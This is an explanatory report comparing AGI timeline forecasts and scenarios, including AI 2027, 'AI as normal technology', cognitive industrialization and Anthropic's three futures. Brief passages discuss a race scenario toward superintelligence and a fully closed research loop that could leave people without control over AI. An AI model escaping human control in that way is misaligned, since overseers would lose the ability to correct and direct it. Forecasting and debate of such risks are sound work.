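The simplest version of the forecast uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's engineers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that uplift at the leading labs was 2, and that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months. He thought a lab could do without human programmers at an uplift of about 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived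 from Anthropic's staff surveys, would give November 2027.

The group's dates have moved in both directions since it published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In February 2026 its members judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario and moved their forecast for AGI later, to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Soon afterwards, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough at programming that a lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

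Forecasts changed most in November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. A lab would choose such an AI on its own over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

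The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They discarded the simulated futures that didn't match METR's estimate, and in the rest the median date for the AI researcher was February 2027. The date was later when the simulations also had to match a smaller effect in May 2026. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

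The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, such as its staff's reports of their own productivity. An error in that data would affect more than one of them. The model that gave the latest observation a 4% chance may also be flawed, and Lifland and colleagues couldn't establish how. They were right to revise their forecast, because the simple extrapolations also point to dates before 2029, but the exact month in 2027 deserves little weight.

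Their dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Suppose an automated AI researcher has a 50% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and a slowdown that would delay it past 2027 has a 30% chance of happening. The overall chance of it arriving in 2027 is then 35% (0.5 × 0.7). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 below 50%, but not far below, and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's assessment.

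Many forecasters revised their dates after reading the same assessment, so their new dates are not independent evidence. These forecasters also belong to what Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls a small world, and many of its premises remain hotly contested outside it.

Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, draws on a wider group. In early 2026 it gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). In 2020 its median forecast was about 50 years away. TechBullion isn't always reliable (it gives the 2023 survey's forecast as 2040 instead of 2047), but Sarma and colleagues describe a similar shift on Metaculus, from about 50 years away to about five. Forecasts moved closer even on the questions that require AI to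 control robots. The 2033 median predates GPT-6 Astra and METR's assessment, so it may be well out of date.

TechBullion reports that in January 2026, users of the betting site Kalshi gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030. Such a bet pays out according to the site's rules for recognising AGI, so anyone quoting the figure should read those rules first.

### What individual forecasters say

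Shane Legg has given two forecasts for minimal AGI with nearly the same date. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, as CNA reported. On 25 November he gave a provisional 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028, according to Digg. If "by 2028" includes 2028, Legg raised the probability and moved the deadline a year earlier.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a narrower prediction in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He thinks that by the end of 2028 somebody will probably be able to tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and leave it to do the whole job. Axios pointed out that the announcement also served Anthropic's image as the responsible lab.

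Gary Marcus rejected the 2027 date in November 2025. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he called such forecasts practically marketing material for companies that want to raise money, and cited Kokotajlo's later dates in support. A year later Kokotajlo had returned to 2027, so his dates no longer support Marcus, though Marcus's own argument doesn't depend on them. Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, makes the more basic objection that the term "AGI" should be dropped, so a date for it would settle little for him.

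| Who | When | What would arrive | Forecast | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 (provisional) | Digg |
| Demis Hassabis | Second half of 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | Two to three years, with no probability | Tom's Guide |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI that trains its successor by itself | Over 60% by the end of 2028 | Axios |
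| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Patel |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Patel |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 | Patel |
| Scott Alexander | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | Astral Codex Ten |
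| Gary Marcus | November 2025 | AGI | Not in 2027, and probably not this decade | Marcus |

### Converting dates to one definition

Kokotajlo's date of 2027 is for superintelligence and Erdil's date of 2040 is for full automation, which would presumably include physical work, so the two dates aren't directly comparable. Kokotajlo also told Patel he sees an over 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil put the same chance at about 20%.

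That is still a real disagreement. Erdil's forecast gives odds of 1 to 4 and Kokotajlo's gives at least 1 to 1, so to reach Kokotajlo's forecast, Erdil would need evidence at least four times as likely if such an AI will arrive before 2029 as if it won't. Whether the difference matters depends on the decision. A precaution that costs $1 million and would save $10 million if such an AI arrived before 2029 is worth buying on either forecast, since the expected saving is $2 million at 20% and $5 million at 50%. If it would save only $3 million, the expected savings are $0.6 million and $1.5 million, so it is worth buying only on Kokotajlo's forecast.

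Converting dates to the same definition can also reveal a disagreement. Legg and Hassabis, who co-founded the same company, both seem to expect AGI around 2028. But Legg's date is for minimal AGI, and he has said that full AGI would follow three to six years later, according to The Decoder. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, full AGI would arrive between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis's AGI is close to Legg's full AGI, and he expects it in 2028 or 2029. On the same definition, their forecasts are two to six years apart. Legg may have shortened his interval since then, as many forecasters have, in which case the gap would be smaller.

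### Forecasts that have come due

Two recent reviews of past forecasts seem to contradict each other. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled predictions had come true: that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were all too early:

- Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
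- Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the previous 18 months. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

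The panel of experts and superforecasters also underestimated how fast time horizons would grow. In spring 2026 it expected the best model's horizon at an 80% success rate to be about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Even people who follow the trend closely have underestimated it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* discusses an earlier guess that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. It was already about 12 hours in February.

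The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast.

The two reviews differ partly because they cover different people and different kinds of events. The Ledger picks the most prominent public predictions, which tend to be bold, while Todd looks mainly at panels and at his own forecasts. Most of the forecasts that expected progress too late were about test scores, hard problems and revenue, while three of the four that expected it too early were about AI taking over work that people do. Amodei's prediction missed its deadline but was not far off at his own company, Anthropic, where Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added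 by May 2026.

Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. This fits the same pattern and suggests treating a date for what AI can do in tests differently from a date for what it will do in the economy. For example, the survey dates for high-level machine intelligence may well be too late, but we can't tell by how much from the error in the mathematics forecasts, because the definition covers every task, including physical work.

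Todd found that company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, and only slightly. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. The same rule would stretch Hassabis's two to three years to between two and nine, though a rule based on short forecasts may not work for longer ones.

TechBullion reports that Musk predicted AGI by the end of 2026, after his earlier prediction of 2025 proved wrong. It also reports that in February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. Suleyman's prediction will be easier to check than Musk's because it specifies the kind of work, though somebody will still have to decide which professionals to compare the AI with.

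## How to compare scenarios for the coming decades

A forecast gives the probability of an event, while a scenario is a story about the future that shows how a set of assumptions fit together. A detailed scenario is almost always unlikely to come true as a whole. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance (0.8^10). A scenario can still be useful because its writers have to explain what happens between an AI that writes code and an AI that transforms medicine, and readers who disagree can find the step they doubt.

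Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. Because a conflict over Taiwan is plausible and would have serious consequences, planners prepare for it without first agreeing on how likely it is. Zvi similarly argues that plans should work if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and include a fallback in case progress takes longer.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It tells the story of a fictional lab, OpenBrain, that concentrates on building AI to speed up AI research. They called it both their best guess and one of many possible futures, so it is closer to a forecast than most scenarios are. The story has four milestones:

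- Superhuman coder (March 2027): AI does the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough for the lab to run many copies.
- Superhuman AI researcher (August 2027): the same is true of all the mental work in AI research.
- Superintelligent AI researcher (November 2027): AI is vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher.
- Artificial superintelligence (December 2027): AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

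These dates come from the "race" ending. In the other ending, which starts from roughly the same premises, the lab slows down.

Kokotajlo and colleagues calculate the time between two milestones by estimating how long people would need without AI, then shortening it to allow for AI's help. For example, if people would need three years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher, and AI makes the work seven times faster on average, that step takes about five months (both inputs are invented). The table shows how much faster OpenBrain's algorithms improve than they would without AI.

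| Date in the scenario | What AI can do | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help with coding | 1.5 times faster |
| January 2027 | Almost match top experts at running experiments | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Do all the coding | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research, with a few people still adding value | 10 times |
| August 2027 | Do all the research | 25 times |
| September 2027 | The same, with 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed | 50 times |

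Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress in the scenario. The other half comes from growth in compute, which continues at its normal pace, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithms makes overall AI progress only about five times faster. The scenario also allows for bottlenecks, so although OpenBrain's AI workforce in March 2027 is equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times faster, algorithmic progress is only four times faster.

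The weakest assumption is that research can keep accelerating from the superhuman coder to superintelligence without running out of compute for experiments or ideas that work. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. They also point out that if human researchers would hit a method's limits in five to ten years, AI working 100 times faster would hit them in 18 to 37 days. The acceleration could therefore end before AI reaches superintelligence.

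### How AI 2027 has done so far

The predictions for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development. Accurate predictions so far are therefore good evidence that the trends have continued, but much weaker evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario with what happened in its first year.

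| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score at fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading lab's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading lab valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading lab's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The group found that the quantities it could measure had changed, on average, at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, such as agents that were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about compute, so the group averaged by category to keep compute from dominating. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%. METR's time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, grew at 66% of the pace on the graph published with *AI 2027*, but that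 graph contained an error, and growth was 104% of the pace on a corrected version.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. It found the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate, but considered the section on mid-2026 more of a miss. In that section, China's leadership nationalises AI research and starts to merge the country's AI projects, but the group had seen no sign of either. The section was nearly right about how far Chinese models would lag, giving six months when the gap was about seven. Revenue has kept up with the scenario, which has the leading company reaching $55 billion a year in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in July, so at least one of them had already reached $50 billion.

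In November Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was accelerating progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. This was surprising, because AI's contribution to research had been one of the measures furthest behind in August. A cruder calculation gives a smaller lead. If algorithms account for half of progress, they would have to improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast (0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5). In the scenario, algorithms improve 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026 and 3 times as fast in January 2027, so the lead would be about two or three months.

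The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters more than the choice of method. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If AI caused 80% of the increase, algorithmic progress would be 1.5 to 4.2 times as fast by the same calculation. That range spans the scenario's early 2026 to its March 2027, so Anthropic could be anywhere from at least six months behind the scenario to about five months ahead of it.

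### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor presented a very different view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent.

In their account, a technology changes the economy through several steps, each with its own speed limit. Invention produces a new method or model. Adoption means that people and organisations start to use products based on it, and this can be slow where mistakes are dangerous. Diffusion means that whole industries reorganise their work, training and rules around it. In a hypothetical case, an AI for diagnosing patients takes two years to invent, five to reach the first hospitals and 15 to spread through the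 health system. If automated research made invention ten times faster, the total would fall only from 22 years to 20.2.

In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he expects AI's main effects to come over decades, not months or years. His argument doesn't depend on AI staying weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that people who adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might not have understood it. By the same reasoning, AI's mathematical proofs in 2026 don't refute their view.

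Faster progress inside the labs is a harder test of the framework. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but argues that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

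When Anthropic published the chart in which Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research, Narayanan replied that delegating tasks is not the same as automating a whole process, and that neither is the same as faster progress or an intelligence explosion. He pointed to software engineering, where AI writes nearly all the code for many teams, but they still need engineers and the benefits to users are unclear. He also suspects that researchers who rely on similar models will come up with similar ideas, so each will produce more while the field as a whole learns less. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify, but not the essential, hard-to-define work between tasks.

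METR's assessment is evidence against part of this reply, because it measured how quickly Anthropic's models improved, not how much work the staff delegated. Narayanan could answer that higher benchmark scores aren't necessarily real progress, which he thinks can be recognized only in retrospect. That may be true of science in general, but it makes his view hard to test in the meantime.

The weakest assumption is that people will keep doing the work between tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay that uses two case studies to give early evidence that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Narayanan doesn't rely on this evidence, because agents may soon overcome these limits. If they also learn to choose and coordinate the work, a lab could run its research without people. Narayanan accepts that such a fully closed loop could cause people to lose control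 over AI, and considers it a better target for regulation than compute thresholds.

### Cognitive industrialization

*From AGI to ASI*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, describes a scenario called "cognitive industrialization", in which AI has to become cheaper but not more capable. It projects forward the yearly growth in effective compute from better chips (1.5 times), higher spending (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times). Together, these multiply effective compute by about 11 each year. Rounded down to 10, that is a 10-billion-fold increase over a decade. For every copy of an AI system that can run today, 10 billion could then run, which is more than the number of people.

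Spending is unlikely to keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, since ten more years at that rate would multiply it by about 9,500. But the cost of a fixed job doesn't depend on total spending. It falls by a factor of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 a year, which the researchers round down to 4. The table shows what a job that costs $1 billion today would cost at that rate, at a slower rate, and at a faster one.

| Yearly fall in cost | After 3 years | After 6 years | After 10 years |
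|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (better hardware only) | $296 million | $88 million | $17 million |
| 4 times (the researchers' estimate) | $16 million | $244,000 | $954 |
| 10 times | $1 million | $1,000 | 10 cents |

Prices have recently fallen more than fourfold a year. Of two studies the researchers cite, one found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and the other found a factor of 13, though price competition explains some of the decline. If the trend continues, mental work that today's AI can do would become a commodity, with standard products and interchangeable suppliers. For example, almost anyone could pay a few dollars to repeat a search that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system.

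The weakest assumption is that algorithms will keep getting more efficient even if the best models stop improving. The same research often produces both kinds of gain, so if labs ran out of ideas for better models, they might also run out of ideas for cheaper ones. With better hardware alone, the $1 billion job would still cost $88 million after six years. The researchers expect some commoditisation even if the trends last only another five years. If costs fell fourfold each year, that job would then cost just under $1 million.

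Customers also don't always spend less when costs fall. If hackers can afford four times as many attempts to break into a bank, the bank may have to run four times as many checks and so save nothing. The newest models may also need much more compute than today's, and customers may need those models for much of their work.

### Anthropic's three futures

In June 2026 Anthropic described three possible futures, without giving dates:

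- Progress stalls. More compute and data may never give AI the judgement of a great researcher, or chips and electricity may run short. Today's AI still spreads, and a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000.
- Gains compound. AI does most of the work of developing AI, while people set the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.
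- AI builds its successors. Compute and more efficient algorithms set the pace of AI development, and people mostly oversee and check the work.

Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, because every ability it can measure is still improving along the same curve. This suggests more progress soon, but a curve that eventually levels off can look the same until it starts to flatten. The company thinks it is probably heading for the future in which gains compound. It considers the third future plausible, and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the article, separately thinks that future is likely by the end of 2028.

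The weak point of the compounding future is that people have to judge an enormous amount of work. If 100 people did the work of 100,000, each would be responsible for the output of 1,000. In a 2,000-hour working year, each would have two hours to direct and check what would take one person a year. They would have to let AI do most of the checking, which would bring them much closer to the third future. Anthropic already has trouble reviewing all of Claude's code, and its staff come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

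The third future depends on AI acquiring research judgement as it acquired other skills. Anthropic notes that models once failed to explain jokes and later learned to. But a model can learn about jokes from a huge number of examples, and there are far fewer examples of good decisions about what to research. Even if AI did learn research judgement, Anthropic expects most people's lives to change more slowly than AI itself, because finding out what a drug does over decades of use would still take decades.

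### The assumptions side by side

Each of Anthropic's three futures has its own row in the table. The entries for r, the returns to research effort, are inferred from the pace each scenario describes.

| Scenario | Definition reached | Share of AI research automated | r | Physical limits | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Superintelligence by December 2027 | All by August 2027 | Above 1 through 2027 | Compute for experiments slows research but doesn't stop it | Companies adopt cheap AI workers within months |
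| Normal technology | No threshold matters | Possibly every defined task, but not the work between them | Open, but no explosion | Real-world testing slows many uses | Decades |
| Cognitive industrialization | None beyond today's abilities | Today's share is enough | Any value | Chips and energy limit total use more than cost per job | Wide, as prices fall |
| Anthropic: progress stalls | None beyond today's abilities | About today's share | Too low to keep progress going, unless supplies are the limit | Chips or electricity may run short | Today's AI keeps spreading |
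| Anthropic: gains compound | Not specified | Most, with people setting direction | Doesn't yet apply, because people still direct the research | Human review and compute | Fast in organisations that remove their bottlenecks |
| Anthropic: AI builds its successors | AI that can do all AI research | All | Above 1 if progress keeps accelerating | Compute limits AI research, and trials limit medicine | Fast in some fields, slow in daily life |

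Some of these scenarios can be true together. Cheap AI could spread through offices while a lab automates its research, and hospitals could still take decades to change. AI 2027 conflicts more directly with the normal-technology view that people will remain a bottleneck, because it predicts a sudden change once AI takes over research.

### What would favour one scenario over another

The next table lists an observation for each pair. For Anthropic, it uses the future in which gains compound, because the company considers that future likely.

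| Pair | What to look at | Result that favours each |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 or normal technology | The pace of progress at a lab where AI does nearly every defined research task | About ten times the old pace favours AI 2027, and two or three times favours normal technology |
| AI 2027 or cognitive industrialization | What the best models of late 2027 can do | Research that no 2026 model could do at any price favours AI 2027, and the same work at a lower price favours cognitive industrialization |
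| AI 2027 or Anthropic | A fair sample of decisions about what to research next | AI choosing better than the lab's best people favours AI 2027, and people choosing better favours Anthropic |
| Normal technology or cognitive industrialization | Use of AI by hospitals, courts and insurers after a large fall in price | Little change favours normal technology, and a rapid rise favours cognitive industrialization |
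| Normal technology or Anthropic | Companies of about 100 people that rely on AI agents | Continued need for large staffs favours normal technology, and small firms matching rivals 100 times their size favours Anthropic |
| Cognitive industrialization or Anthropic | Which models customers pay for | Old abilities at low prices favour cognitive industrialization, and steady demand for each new model's extra ability favours Anthropic |

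AI 2027 will be the easiest to check because it predicts that algorithms will be improving ten times faster by June 2027. A delay of a few months would be weak evidence against its mechanism. It would be much stronger evidence if a lab automated nearly all its research tasks and still worked at only twice its old pace. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, almost a year after the superhuman researcher appears in AI 2027. Claims about decades take much longer to test, though the price of AI and its use in hospitals could provide evidence within a few years.

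Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on events that would make planners reconsider a slow scenario, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or "substantially" automating more than half of AI research. Whether Anthropic has already passed the second threshold depends on what "substantially" means. By the company's own figures, Claude led 26% of its AI research in August 2026 but did at least large parts of the task in more than 90%.
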